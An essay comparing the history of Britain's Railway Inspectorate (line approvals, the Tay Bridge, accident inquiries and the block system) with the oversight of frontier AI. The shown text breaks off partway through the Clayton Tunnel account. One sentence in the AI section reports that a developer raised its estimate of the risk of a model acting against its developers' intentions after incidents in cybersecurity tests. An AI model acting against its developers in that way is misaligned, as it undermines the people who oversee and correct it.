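# Did railway safety mature through inspection, and can AI follow that path?

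## What are the railway inspectorate and frontier AI, and why compare them?

The Railway Inspectorate is the government body that oversees safety on Britain's railways. It dates from 1840, when Parliament allowed the Board of Trade, the department then responsible for commerce, to send inspectors onto any line in the country. From then until 2005, it also investigated accidents. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them.

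Railways and frontier AI are worth comparing for political reasons, though they have almost nothing in common as machinery. Private companies brought each technology into public use before anyone knew all the ways it could fail, and governments had to decide how closely to watch. The railway side is unusually well documented. The National Archives' *Board of Trade Railway Department and Ministry of Transport*, a catalogue entry for 378 volumes of official papers, lists a clear run of accident reports from 1853 to 1975, many with statements from passengers and railway workers.

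### Britain's railways around 1840

The first passenger lines, the Stockton and Darlington and the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1825 and 1830. The network grew from 98 miles in 1830 to 1,498 in 1840 and 6,621 in 1850, according to *Railway expansion*, a table on the history website The Peel Web. The site also reports that passenger numbers rose from 5.5 million in 1838 to 30 million in 1845. At the height of the boom, in 1846, promoters brought more than 700 railway bills before Parliament, and, according to UK Parliament's history, officials had to put up temporary wooden rooms outside Westminster to house the committees.

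Private companies built and ran the whole railway network. Each line needed its own Act of Parliament. *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) describes such an Act as a bargain in which the company gained the right to buy land and cross public roads, and accepted a ceiling on its tolls. Many people regarded the Act as a contract that later Parliaments had no right to alter. It was fairly common for MPs to sit on railway boards, and as late as 1870 one MP who was a director of the Great Western Railway argued that shareholders had invested on settled conditions and that new liabilities would be unjust.

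Nobody had run trains at this scale before, and the companies made up their working methods as they went. They kept trains apart by letting each one leave a set number of minutes after the last. Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate* says that an early inspector, Captain Melhuish, found clocks in different towns disagreeing by 10 to 15 minutes, which was a problem for a system that relied on time to prevent collisions. In 1836, James Morrison, an MP who wanted Parliament to keep the power to revise railway charges, complained that engines and management were "in their infancy" while the Commons legislated as though they were mature.

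Engineers disagreed about whether the state should step in. *The Inspector's Dilemma* (Stanley, 2021) recounts that George Stephenson, who had built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, wanted government oversight of new lines because he feared "wild and visionary schemes". Isambard Kingdom Brunel of the Great Western opposed any interference.

A parliamentary committee that began work in 1839 made the case for government action. Earlier Acts had treated a railway like a toll road, on which anyone could run an engine after paying the company. The committee found this unworkable, since an outsider had no right to water for the engine or a platform for passengers. It was also dangerous, because safety required each line to be under a single management. That meant a monopoly, and the committee concluded that a private monopoly with such extensive powers needed some outside control.

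### The Board of Trade and its inspectors

The Board of Trade was formally a committee of the Privy Council, the monarch's official advisers, but operated as a government department under a minister. According to Bailey, its new Railway Department began with a staff of three: a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* let the Board appoint inspectors and require companies to submit figures on their traffic and on accidents that caused injury. Under the Act, no one could become an inspector if they had been a railway director or held a company post within the past year.

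That rule helps explain why the Board chose inspectors from the Royal Engineers, the army's construction corps, since many of the people who understood railways in 1840 worked for a railway company. The corps' officers knew about bridges and earthworks and were independent of the companies. Lieutenant-Colonel Sir Frederick Smith was the first inspector, and the inspectorate kept recruiting from the corps until 1988. The rule did not stop inspectors from leaving to work for railway companies. Captain Joshua Coddington became an inspector in 1844, received repeated offers from railway companies while in post, and left after three years to manage the Caledonian Railway, according to Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*.

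The railway inspectorate was small for most of its history. Hansard records that in 1924 a minister told an MP that the government employed eight people to inspect railways and tramways, at a cost of £7,200 a year. The railway network was then about 20,000 miles long. Charles Scrope Hutchinson, an inspector from 1867 to 1895, carried out 6,500 inspections and 1,100 accident inquiries, or more than four inspections a week for 28 years and an inquiry every nine or ten days. The number of inspectors grew substantially only after a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates the railways and houses the inspectorate, says the number rose from 30 to 100 in the five years after the public inquiry into that crash.

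The main dates in the inspectorate's history are these:

- **1840:** Parliament allowed the Board of Trade to appoint railway inspectors.
- **1842:** In the *Railway Regulation Act 1842* Parliament let the Board postpone the opening of a line that an inspector judged dangerous.
- **1871:** Inspectors received formal powers to investigate train accidents.
- **1889:** After a runaway train killed about 80 people near Armagh, in Ireland, Parliament made safer brakes and signalling compulsory on passenger lines.
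- **1990:** The inspectorate moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for most other workplaces.
- **2005:** A new independent body, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, took over the investigation of accidents.

### Three jobs that share the name "inspection"

The word "inspection" covers three different jobs in this history, and a state can be strict about one while neglecting another.

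New passenger works had to pass inspection before use. Melhuish made the first such inspection of a new line on 28 October 1840. Under the later procedure that Warburton describes, an inspecting officer examined the plans a company submitted, then visited the finished works and reported whether they were fit to open. Goods lines, renewals and maintenance were exempt, and the inspectors mostly had no say over the design of locomotives and carriages.

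Approval also depends on what an inspector can test on the day. In 1878 Hutchinson examined the new bridge over the Tay in Scotland and had six engines, coupled together, driven across it. They crossed safely. He wrote that he would have liked to see the effect of a high wind on a train of carriages. In December 1879 the bridge collapsed in a gale with a train on it, killing more than 70 people.

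Routine checking means inspecting a railway in ordinary service, when nothing has gone wrong. The 1840 Act let an inspector enter any railway "at all reasonable Times", but it didn't require regular visits, and a department of three could hardly have patrolled 1,500 miles. Warburton lists the inspectorate's chief functions as approving new works, investigating accidents and giving the minister technical advice. Today's inspectors do check working railways, and ORR can enter premises, serve notices that require improvements or prohibit an activity, and prosecute.

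The third job, investigation, follows an accident, and the Board of Trade began it at once. In September 1840 The Spectator reported that a lieutenant-colonel of the Royal Engineers was on the Eastern Counties Railway looking into recent accidents there. By 1856 the work had become regular. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for that year counts 71 inquiries, in each of which an inspector investigated a single accident and reported on its causes. Most of what people admire in the Victorian inspectorate belongs to this third job, while "heavy supervision" more naturally suggests the first two.

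### What frontier AI is

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build frontier AI models. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text and other data, which gives it general abilities. Further training, known as post-training, refines it for particular tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article, describes post-training as a growing source of improvement. The largest training runs of 2025 likely used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a scientific review. Many people use these models as chatbots. Developers also sell them as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

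Before release, the developer tests the model for useful and dangerous abilities and publishes results in a document called a system card. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported its own evaluations alongside tests by METR, an outside research group. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

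A developer can give different users different versions of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos. Developers also monitor models for misuse and malfunction after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring "defence-in-depth". The company that makes an AI model therefore does much of what a railway inspector did before a line opened.

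### The claim and the evidence that would test it

Governments could use a common story about the railways as a model for supervising AI. In this story, supervision was heavy at first and eased as the companies earned trust, and the industry learned to be safe from its accidents. People tend to treat these as a single claim, but either could be true without the other.

Earned trust here means that the state relaxes supervision because an operator's safety record or management has proved good. To support the first claim, the history would have to include an early period of strict control, then an identifiable point at which the state gave up a power or checked less often, with officials at the time citing the good record as their reason. The clearest case would be lighter treatment for a safe company than for a dangerous one. The Board of Trade had the figures to attempt this. In its 1856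 report, it compared casualties with traffic on each line and noted that some companies carried passengers more safely than others and that certain lines had gone six years without an accident.

The claim would be weaker if supervision had been light from the start, because the railways could not have earned what they already had, or if the inspectorate's powers had grown as the safety record improved. Supervision relaxed for reasons other than the safety record would not support the claim either. Parliament lowered construction standards for minor lines in 1896 to make them cheaper. A century later, an HSE report quoted by Stanley attributed the inspectorate's "light touch" to "a political climate of deregulation". The safety record was not part of either explanation.

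The regulator, ORR, supports the second claim. It wrote in *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015) that the improvement has "mostly come about through the work of the Railway Inspectorate", an understandable view in an anniversary article by the inspectorate's parent body. Safety certainly improved, with 788 railway workers killed in 1874 and four in 2014–15, according to the same article. But the fall in deaths doesn't show what caused it. Inspectors can have only part of the credit for workers' safety, because Esbester finds in *Business, the State, and Railway Employee* that state intervention on workers' behalf increased sharply only after 1898. ORR's longest-serving inspector, interviewed for the article, attributed the gains in staff safety mainly to a change of culture, though he thought the inspectorate's nagging had a good deal to do with that change.

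Better evidence would show an inspector identifying the cause of one kind of accident and recommending a remedy, companies adopting it, and accidents of that kind then becoming rarer relative to the traffic. If the same accident kept happening after the report, or if companies changed only when forced to by law or the cost of compensation, people may have learned from accidents without making the railways much safer.

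By February 1842, the Board of Trade's officers already believed that railways had learned to prevent some collisions. In their report, which The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reprints in part, they counted 17 accidents between August 1840 and April 1841 in which a train or engine ran into another ahead of it on the same line, and five in the following nine months. They thought the drop was too large to be chance and attributed much of it to precautions their chief inspector had suggested, such as fixed signals at stations, better tail lamps and proper timetables.

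This is the right kind of evidence, since it links a specific remedy to a specific danger at a time when the network was growing. But it is weak, because the periods are short, the numbers are small, and the department was assessing its own work. The officers also credited growing experience and the prosecution of engine drivers for other improvements in the same returns. The danger persisted, and in 1856 collisions injured 257 of the 282 passengers hurt through no fault of their own. The railways carried many times more people by then than in 1841, so that figure doesn't show whether each passenger had become safer.

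## Did British railways begin under heavy supervision?

British railways began under light supervision, and the inspectors' legal powers grew over time, which is the reverse of the common story. The one strict exception was that, from 1842, the Board of Trade could keep a new passenger line shut until an inspector thought it safe. Once trains were running, the Board had almost no power to make a company change anything, even in the mid-1880s.

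The rule that a man with a red flag must walk ahead of a vehicle comes from the Locomotives Act of 1865, which applied to steam engines on public roads, not to trains.

### The powers, Act by Act

The 1840 Act was mainly a means of collecting information. A company had to give a month's notice before it opened a line, and owed £20 for every day it ran trains without having done so. The UK Parliament required nothing more for an opening, so a company could open a line even if an inspector had visited it and concluded that it was dangerous. Companies also had to send the Board figures, known as returns, and an officer who knowingly falsified them committed a crime. The Board could veto the bye-laws that companies imposed on passengers and other outsiders, but not the rules for the staff who ran the trains.

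Two years later the UK Parliament required approval as well as notice before a line could open. A company now had to announce the opening a month ahead, then give ten days' notice that the line was ready for inspection. If the inspector reported in writing that opening it would endanger the public, because the works were incomplete or the arrangements for running trains were inadequate, the Board could postpone the opening for up to a month. It could do so again each time a fresh inspection gave the same result. An order bound the company only if it came with a copy of the report, so the company could see the inspector's reasons. The new rules did not cover goods lines, which the 1840 Act had included.

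The 1842 Act gave the Board much less power over lines already open. Companies had to maintain their fences and keep level-crossing gates closed across the road. If two companies shared a station or junction and couldn't agree on how to work it safely, the Board could decide, but only if one of them asked. It could attach conditions when neighbouring landowners used their right to connect private branch lines. It could also authorise a willing company to replace a dangerous level crossing with a bridge at its own expense. None of these provisions let the Board order a company to change its signals, brakes or timetable.

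The Act did improve accident reporting. Companies had 48 hours to report any accident that seriously injured a member of the public, and the Board could demand returns of serious accidents even when nobody was hurt. Courts could not use those returns as evidence, which removed one possible reason for companies to hide the facts.

The Board's accident inquiries had a weak legal basis for three decades. An administrative historian quoted in *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge disaster inquiry* (2024) called the basis for the early ones "dubious". UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* corrected this. Inspectors could now summon a company's employees and demand its books and papers, and anyone who withheld documents risked a fine of up to £10 a day. Companies had to report injuries to anyone, including their own workers, and every collision or derailment involving a passenger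 train. The Board had to publish the inspectors' accident reports, and in serious cases it could order a formal investigation in open court, with witnesses on oath. After the Tay Bridge inquiry, it did not use that procedure for almost 90 years.

Under the same Act, no inspector could "exercise any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". An inspector might establish why people had died at a junction and still have no authority to make the company alter it.

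Meanwhile, approval became stricter. The 1871 Act extended it to new tracks, stations, junctions and level crossings on passenger lines already open. The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873* let the Board renew a postponement month after month, without sending the inspector back, until the company said it had done everything he required.

### How a line won approval

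The Board of Trade's *Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway* include an example from the summer of 1858, when the Belfast and County Down Railway wanted to open about 12 miles of single track between Comber and Ballynahinch. Captain Henry Tyler inspected the line in June and found track not yet bolted down, missing signals, and rock cuttings whose sides were too close to passing carriages. The company's own engineer had also found the work behind schedule, and the company withdrew its notice of opening.

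In July Lieutenant-Colonel William Yolland reinspected the line and found much of Tyler's list still undone. He added that the posts holding up the station roof at Comber were too near the rails, and that the signals should be rehung so that they would show danger if a wire broke. The Board postponed the opening for a month. In August Captain George Ross found fewer faults, but enough for a second postponement. He passed the works on 30 August.

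By then the inspectors had also found that the company had mixed up two road crossings at Saintfield, a few hundred yards apart. Parliament had allowed a level crossing at one road but not at the other, and the company had built a bridge where the level crossing was permitted and a level crossing where it was not. The directors apologised and pointed out that the townspeople preferred the level crossing. The Board let the line open in September on condition that the company run only one engine on it at a time and start at once on the missing bridge, which the company's engineer expected to cost at least £1,600.

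This was real supervision. Three officers visited the line in one summer and inspected it signal by signal, and the company could not carry paying passengers until they were satisfied. It's hard to find anything comparable in the law on lines already in use.

Even so, part of the bargain was hard to enforce. The company's chairman and secretary had signed a promise to run one engine at a time, and the Board commonly accepted such promises before it let a single-track line open. Francis Channing, an MP, told the Commons in 1886 that no court would enforce them. According to Hansard, he believed the Board could act only if the company then filed a false return about how it worked the line. Channing was promoting a Bill to strengthen the Board, so he had reason to dwell on its weaknesses, but an accident on the Somerset and Dorset Railway that February gave him a good example. The company had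 reported that it worked its single line by a recognised safety system, but an official in Bath was actually arranging by telegraph where trains should pass each other.

### The North British line

Approval also depended on the judgement of the person giving it. In June 1846 Major-General Charles Pasley, then head of the inspectorate, passed the North British Railway's new line from Edinburgh to Berwick. In September heavy rain broke up its bridges and earthworks and put 19 miles of track out of use. The company patched the line with temporary works, which Pasley approved orally, and some of those failed too.

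*The Use of General Pasley*, a Spectator editorial published that November, mocked the inspector's leniency. Directors in a hurry need only drive him down their line, the magazine wrote, and "if he is not killed he will be quite satisfied". The editorial also argued that a weak test might leave the public worse off than no test. A company that knew how little would satisfy Pasley could cut its building costs until the line only just met his standard, and passengers would take his approval as a sign of safety.

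The editorial is a polemic and repeats some of Pasley's remarks as hearsay, so it is poor evidence of how carefully he had looked. But the works certainly failed. The government abolished his post that same month, and he left the inspectorate. For four years the Board had had the power to postpone openings, but it didn't help on this line because Pasley, who was entitled to trigger it, saw no danger.

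### The viaduct at Torksey

Captain Lintorn Simmons took the opposite risk three years later. The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway had built a viaduct over the River Trent at Torksey, with two 130-foot spans carried on box girders, hollow beams made of riveted iron plates. *Torksey Viaduct over River Trent*, Historic England's official listing, describes it as one of the earliest examples of the form. Angry engineers said Simmons had rejected a sound bridge because it was new.

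The trade magazine Rail Engineer recounts that on 21 December 1849 Simmons had two locomotives placed on each track above one span of the bridge and found that the girders sagged almost an inch and a quarter, more than he had expected. He refused to approve the bridge until the company strengthened it, citing the sag and what he considered imperfect riveting and uneven girders.

Because the design was new, engineers had no agreed way to calculate its strength. John Fowler, who had designed the viaduct, pointed out that the four locomotives it had carried weighed 148 tons, not the 80 Simmons had assumed. Simmons recalculated and kept to his conclusion. At the Institution of Civil Engineers, the profession's leading body, John Scott Russell objected that Simmons seemed to be using a formula that its inventor had never intended for girders of this type.

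Fowler eventually asked Simmons to name a figure. Simmons replied that a load of 400 tons on one span, including the span's own weight of 164 tons, must not compress the top plate by more than five tons per square inch. Fowler answered that the viaduct already met this requirement. Simmons had treated the two spans as separate beams, but each girder ran unbroken across the central pier, so the far span helped resist the load on the near one.

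Two other engineers, Charles Wild and William Pole, checked the claim and found that each 130-foot span behaved like a simple beam of about 108 feet. For a given load per foot, the stress in a simple beam rises with the square of its length, so the correction reduced the calculated stress by about 30 per cent, to roughly 4.6 tons per square inch, just inside Simmons's limit. On 26 March 1850 they loaded one span with 144 tons of wagons while Simmons watched. The girders' sag was within 0.13 inches of the prediction.

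The engineers threatened to call for a parliamentary inquiry, and Simmons gave way. The company opened the viaduct unaltered in April, although Simmons limited the ballast on the deck to two inches to keep the weight down. Grace's Guide's *Torksey Viaduct*, a page on an industrial history site, reports that another inspector had passed a similar bridge of Fowler's, with longer spans, in 1848. It also reports that the Railway Commissioners, a separate body that held the Board's railway duties from 1846 to 1851, allowed the company to use Torksey at its own risk.

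Fowler was probably right about the bridge. It carried passenger trains until 1959, and although its owners strengthened it in 1877, Historic England attributes that work to heavier traffic. Simmons's refusal did make the engineers demonstrate by measurement what they had only asserted. But it also deprived the company of about four months of traffic and did considerable damage to the inspectorate's standing. Inspectors now knew that if they doubted a new kind of structure, they would have to argue with the whole profession, and that as a small staff of army officers they might well lose.

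### The Tay Bridge and responsibility for new designs

In February 1878, Hutchinson used six coupled engines to test how well the Tay Bridge carried weight. Sideways force from a gale later brought the bridge down. The court of inquiry found that the diagonal bracing between the iron columns, and its fastenings, were too weak to withstand the gale.

There had been warnings about wind. According to the Open University's chronology of the disaster, one of the main girders fell in a storm in February 1877, while the bridge was still under construction. The engineer, Thomas Bouch, had also raised the subject in a letter to Yolland at the inspectorate in October 1869, which is reprinted in *Court of Inquiry Findings*, a page on a website about the disaster. He asked whether he needed to allow for wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland answered within three days that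 the Board did not take it into account. Bouch later lengthened most of the high spans to 245 feet to save the cost of a pier, making them longer than the spans Yolland had advised him on.

Extracts from the court's findings, read to the Commons by an MP and printed in Hansard, show two further weaknesses in the inspection. Workmen had tightened the bracing before Hutchinson arrived, so he saw the bridge at its best, and many of the ties later worked loose. He also recommended a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, but the North British Railway did not enforce it, and drivers often went much faster. Once the line was open, the Board had no routine way to monitor speeds or enforce the limit.

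The three members of the court disagreed about whether to assign blame. Henry Rothery, the lawyer who chaired it, held Bouch mainly to blame for defects in the bridge's design, construction and upkeep. The other two members, both engineers, thought their instructions did not cover assigning blame. One of them, Yolland, was by now chief inspector and had earlier given advice on the bridge. Robert Shiels, who has studied the legal side of the disaster, concludes that Yolland's presence made the inquiry procedurally defective. Rothery left open whether Hutchinson was at fault, but wrote that in future nobody could justify disregarding the wind on such a structure.

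The Board defended itself in July 1880 by describing its job narrowly. It said an inspector's duty was to check that a design broke none of the rules that experience had shown to be necessary for safety. If inspectors vouched for every new design, it argued, they would take over the civil engineer's responsibility, which Parliament had never given them.

There are good arguments for this position. Bouch was supposed to know more about his bridge than a visiting officer could learn in a few days, and an engineer with a government certificate can use it to deflect blame. But accepted rules come from structures that people have already built, and often from those that have fallen down, so there may be no rule for an unusually long or tall bridge. The Board's approach therefore gave the least protection where the danger was hardest to judge, and nobody else had a duty to make an independent check.

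A less famous failure followed early in 1881, when a large part of the Solway Bridge was destroyed. An MP blamed floating ice. According to Hansard, Joseph Chamberlain, the minister who headed the Board of Trade, said the cause was still uncertain but confirmed that an inspector had examined the bridge before it opened and had not reported on any danger from ice.

The Board did adjust. A later answer in Hansard confirms that by July 1880 it had appointed a committee to consider rules on wind pressure. Hansard also records that when a Bill for the Forth bridge came before Parliament in 1882, Chamberlain told MPs that the inspectors had been in frequent communication with the bridge's engineer. Talking to the designer before construction was a better way to deal with an unfamiliar structure than driving engines across it afterwards.

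### Lines already open

The Board inspected new lines but, as a matter of policy, did not regularly survey old ones. In November 1882 two railway bridges collapsed within four days, killing seven men on one line and five passengers on another. An MP asked whether the Board regularly surveyed bridges and rolling stock, as officials did with passenger ships. Chamberlain replied, in Hansard's report, that Parliament had given it no such duty. He said regular surveys would need "an army of officials" and would weaken the companies' own sense of responsibility, which in his opinion would make the railways more dangerous. He was willing to order an inquiry if someone drew his attention to a particular structure.

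As a result, the oldest parts of the network faced the least scrutiny. Lines that opened before the 1842 Act had never needed the Board's approval. Tyler encountered this problem in June 1858 on the Dublin and Belfast Junction Railway, which he was inspecting only because the company had added second tracks. The Board postponed the opening of the new tracks, partly because they lacked signals. In a wooden viaduct on the same railway, Tyler found beams in a bad state after nearly ten years in place. He recommended that the company re-examine the bridge and renew any parts that needed it.

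Channing thought this illogical, since passengers faced the same risks on an old line as on a new one. He called the postponement of openings the Board's "only real power". Inspectors could recommend changes after an accident, but companies could ignore their advice, as Yolland complained in 1867 after a second fatal collision at Walton Junction.

Officials sometimes found a way round the problem. A growing company needed an Act of Parliament for each extension and an inspector's approval before the new section could open. Channing told the Commons that the Board had several times used these occasions to demand safety equipment and other improvements on the company's existing lines. Delay was expensive for a company with money tied up in unfinished works, and installing new signals elsewhere might well cost less.

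He agreed that the practice had done good, but objected to the Board getting its way "by stratagem and obstruction" when Parliament could simply have given it the power. The method was also uneven, because it worked only while a company wanted to expand. A company with a finished network could leave its dangerous old junctions as they were.

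## How did an accident inquiry work, and what did the inspectors learn?

After an accident, an inspector visited the site, questioned the people involved and usually reported within two or three weeks. The Board of Trade then sent the report to the railway company, which could legally ignore it. The inspectors learned from hundreds of these reports that one employee's carelessness seldom fully explained an accident. They also settled on the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes as remedies for the most common collisions.

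### The first inquiry

On 7 August 1840, a train carrying passengers and goods left Leeds for Hull with a large iron casting in one wagon, part of a weighing machine for Hull station. The casting fell onto the rails near Howden and derailed the carriages behind it, killing five passengers. Sir Frederick Smith's report on the accident was the first by an inspector for the Board, according to *An Early Railway Accident and An Early Railway Policeman* (Trendall, 2026).

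Smith measured the load and found that the casting was about 12½ feet long and the wagon only 10. He questioned the driver, the guard and the men who had loaded it. They said either that they had tied the casting down or that they couldn't remember. A civil engineer who had been riding with the victims thought nobody had tied it. Smith recorded this opinion but did not think it right to press it against the word of those who firmly said otherwise.

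He didn't have to settle the point, because a railway policeman had seen a half-inch rope over the fallen casting, worn through by friction, so any lashing had been far too weak. Smith blamed neglect by the staff at Selby, where the wagon had joined the railway, but he also proposed changes that did not depend on identifying who was at fault. He recommended that wagons have a frame to hold large objects, and that the goods foreman inspect each load himself and confirm in writing that it was safe.

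### From the company's notice to the published report

An inquiry began when a railway company notified the Board of Trade of an accident. In 1845 Lord Dalhousie, who headed the Board, told the House of Lords that he knew of no case in which a company had failed to do so. Hansard records that the Duke of Wellington then asked about some luggage trucks that had left the rails near Bridgwater, and Dalhousie answered that the Board had never heard of the accident.

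The Board next decided whether to send an inspector. In Dalhousie's time it usually waited for the coroner's inquest unless the case was very serious, but by 1856 it was acting within days. The Board's *Accidents Appertaining to the Management*, a group of inspectors' reports from that year, includes a collision near Bangor in Wales on 10 March. The Board ordered an inquiry on 14 March, and Tyler reported on 24 March. The pace was much the same half a century later. The Board ordered an inquiry the day after a derailment at Hebden Bridge, and its *BoT Report into Accident at Hebden Bridge* (1912) is dated three weeks after the accident.

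At the site the inspector examined the track, gradients and signals, and worked out how far ahead a driver could have seen. He took evidence from drivers, guards, signalmen and station staff, who often contradicted each other. After a mail train ran into a slower goods train at Bangor, for example, a signalman said he had warned the goods driver to hurry or get out of the way. The driver denied it, and a porter supported the signalman. Until 1871 witnesses did not have to answer the inspector's questions. Captain Douglas Galton, who wrote the Board's general report for 1856, said that inspectors asked them only "on sufferance".

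The inspector then had to say what had caused the accident. In his report on a collision at Rhyl in August 1856, for example, Tyler separated the immediate cause from the underlying causes. An express had hit a goods train standing on the main line, 285 yards outside the station signal. Both brakesmen on the goods train had made mistakes. One could have put the train in a siding, and the other was greasing axles when he should have gone back along the line with a red flag.

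Tyler thought both men deserved some blame, but he also asked why the train had been in danger at all. For many months, it had been scheduled to leave too close ahead of the express. The station also had no distant signal on that side, a signal placed well before a stopping point to warn drivers. The station master had already asked for one in writing after a near miss.

Finally, the Board sent the report to the company's directors with a covering letter. After an explosion on the Metropolitan Railway in 1864, it submitted a report by Tyler "for the careful consideration of the Directors". Thirteen days after the Staplehurst derailment of June 1865, the Board sent the company Captain Rich's report. Before 1871 the public could read a report only after the Board had presented it to Parliament.

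### What the coroner's inquest missed

Britain already investigated sudden deaths through public inquests, in which a coroner and a jury decided how someone had died. Two inquests followed the Howden accident and heard much of the same evidence as Smith. The first jury found accidental death, condemned the "great and inexcusable negligence" of the packing, and imposed a deodand of 50 guineas. A deodand was a medieval penalty on the object that had caused a death, which juries by then used to fine railway companies. The jury also criticised the directors for running trains on Sundays, although the accident had happened on a Friday. The verdict, as Trendall quotes it, includes no recommendation for loading wagons better.

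An inquest could also stall when witnesses disagreed. In June 1866 a goods train broke down in Welwyn Tunnel, north of London, and a second train ran into it. The signalman who had let the second train in swore that he had asked by telegraph whether the line was clear and been told "Yes", but the signalman at the other end swore that he had answered "No". The jury declined to blame either man, according to the Victorian Web's *Scene of the extraordinary accident in the Welwyn tunnel, Great Northern Railway*, which reprints a contemporary news report. An inspector could still ask why the train's safety had depended on a one-word message that left no record.

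Galton objected to relying on inquests because coroners and juries didn't know how railways worked and had no jurisdiction over accidents in which nobody died, even though bad management caused those just as often. He also didn't trust managers to investigate themselves, since they were unlikely to expose their own errors.

Some inquests were thorough. Tyler sat through the one on the Clayton Tunnel collision of 1861 and praised the coroner's work. But a jury had to explain particular deaths, while the inspectors could compare different accidents.

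### How single reports became general lessons

Tyler investigated three collisions on the Chester and Holyhead Railway between March and August 1856 and recommended the same remedy each time. The first, near Bangor, killed a railwayman travelling on the goods train. The goods train had left Conway for Bangor, 14¼ miles away, at about 20 miles an hour. The mail train followed 17 minutes later at 40.

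In 17 minutes the goods train had gained a lead of about 5⅔ miles. The mail was closing the gap at 20 miles an hour, so it would catch up after another 17 minutes and 11⅓ miles. Tyler pointed out that at these speeds the trains would collide about three miles short of Bangor. They collided a little later only because neither driver kept exactly to his usual speed. At the usual speeds, the mail would have had to leave more than 21 minutes after the goods train to avoid catching it before Bangor, but the company's rules required a gap of only five minutes.

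The second collision, in May, was on a steep branch line near Mold. A cattle train broke in two on the hill, leaving 18 of its wagons stranded in a dip. Staff had held the coal train behind it for six minutes, longer than the rules required, but the coal train was too heavy to stop on the slope, and it hit the wagons. Tyler saw no reason to blame anyone involved. The third collision was at Rhyl. A better timetable might have prevented the collisions at Bangor and Rhyl, but no timetable could have allowed for the train breaking in two near Mold. After each collision, Tyler advised the company to use the electric telegraph to keep a train out of a stretch of line until the one in front had left it.

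In February 1857 Galton's general report put these accidents alongside the year's others. Inspectors had investigated 34 collisions, and 16 of them were between trains following each other on the same track. That many in one year pointed to a fault in the rule rather than bad luck.

Galton also sorted all 71 inquiries by cause. Circumstances that nobody could have guarded against contributed to seven accidents and were the only cause of three. Negligence by junior staff contributed to 27 and was the only cause of six. He concluded that most accidents came from problems that managers could have fixed but had left alone through "negligence or false economy". Employees whom companies called careless were often following bad habits that their managers had tolerated for years. On the Great Northern, for example, a fireman said that crews regularly passed caution signals at 35 or 40 miles an hour.

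These figures depend on the inspectors' own judgement and cover only the accidents the Board chose to investigate. Even so, they gave the Board a way to count missing safeguards as well as deaths. By the 1870s the annual reports were doing this routinely. Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson, an MP who wanted the government to take stronger powers, summarised three years of them for the Commons in 1873, in Hansard's *Railway accidents resolution*:

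| Year | Train accidents investigated | Interlocking missing | Block system missing | Too little brake power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 122 | 60 | 43 | 10 |
| 1871 | 159 | 53 | 32 | 6 |
| 1872 | 221 | 42 | 55 | 13 |

An accident could be listed under more than one cause. The New Zealand Times's *Railway Accidents* (1877), a summary of the Board's report for 1876, lists 117 contributing causes for 49 accidents at stations and sidings. Human error contributed to 41 of the accidents, usually together with a missing safeguard or a shortage of track.

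### Time intervals and the block system

Under the time-interval system, a signalman showed a danger signal for five minutes after a train had passed, then a caution signal for another five. If the train broke down, its guard was supposed to use those minutes to run back and warn the next driver. This worked reasonably well if trains ran at similar speeds, drivers could see a long way ahead and staff kept to the rule. But the signalman knew when the last train had passed him but not where it was. At Straffan in Ireland, a passenger train broke down and a goods train running half an hour behind hit it, killing 15 people.

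The block system replaces the gap in time between trains with a gap in distance. The company divides the line into sections, with a signalman at each end of a section and a telegraph between them. Before the first signalman lets a train in, the second must confirm that the section is clear. The second then sets the telegraph instrument to "line blocked" and leaves it there until the train has passed him. If the train breaks down halfway, the instrument stays at "line blocked" and the next train has to wait. With time intervals, the next train could enter once the set time had passed, even if the first was still in the section.

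The inspectors wanted the "absolute" form of the system, which allows only one train in a section at a time. Some companies preferred a "permissive" form, which let a second train follow with a warning and so brought back much of the original danger.

Even the absolute form relied on people. Galton found three collisions in 1856 on lines that already used it. In one, a telegraph clerk forgot that a train had passed him and was due to stop ahead, so he let another follow. In another, a coal train broke down just beyond a signalman who had already reported the line clear behind it.

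The best numerical evidence for the block system came from Selwin-Ibbetson. In 1871 five companies that used it on most of their lines had three collisions on 1,603 miles of railway. Six companies that mostly did not use it had 58 on 6,208 miles, about five times as many per mile. The block system may not account for the whole difference, because these rates don't adjust for the number of trains each company ran, and the six included some of the country's busiest goods railways.

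### Clayton Tunnel, 25 August 1861

Clayton Tunnel, five miles north of Brighton, is about a mile and a quarter long. In 1861 the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway protected it with a telegraph and two signalmen, Killick at the south end and Brown at the north. No train was supposed to enter until Brown had reported the previous one out, but between Brighton and the tunnel the company relied on a five-minute interval between trains. Tyler's report, which the web page *1861 Clayton Tunnel* reproduces at length, shows how the two arrangements failed together.

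Killick's distant signal stood 300 yards before his hut and was partly automatic. A passing engine pressed a lever beside the rail, which released weights that turned the signal to danger. Killick then had to clear it by hand for the next train. He also had a red flag for stop and a white flag for go.

On that Sunday morning two excursion trains were running late, and the station master at Brighton sent off three trains in about seven minutes. They left at roughly 8.28, 8.31 and 8.35, and were still about three and four minutes apart when they reached the tunnel. The minutes in this table are estimates based on those gaps, and the messages follow the account that Tyler thought most likely:

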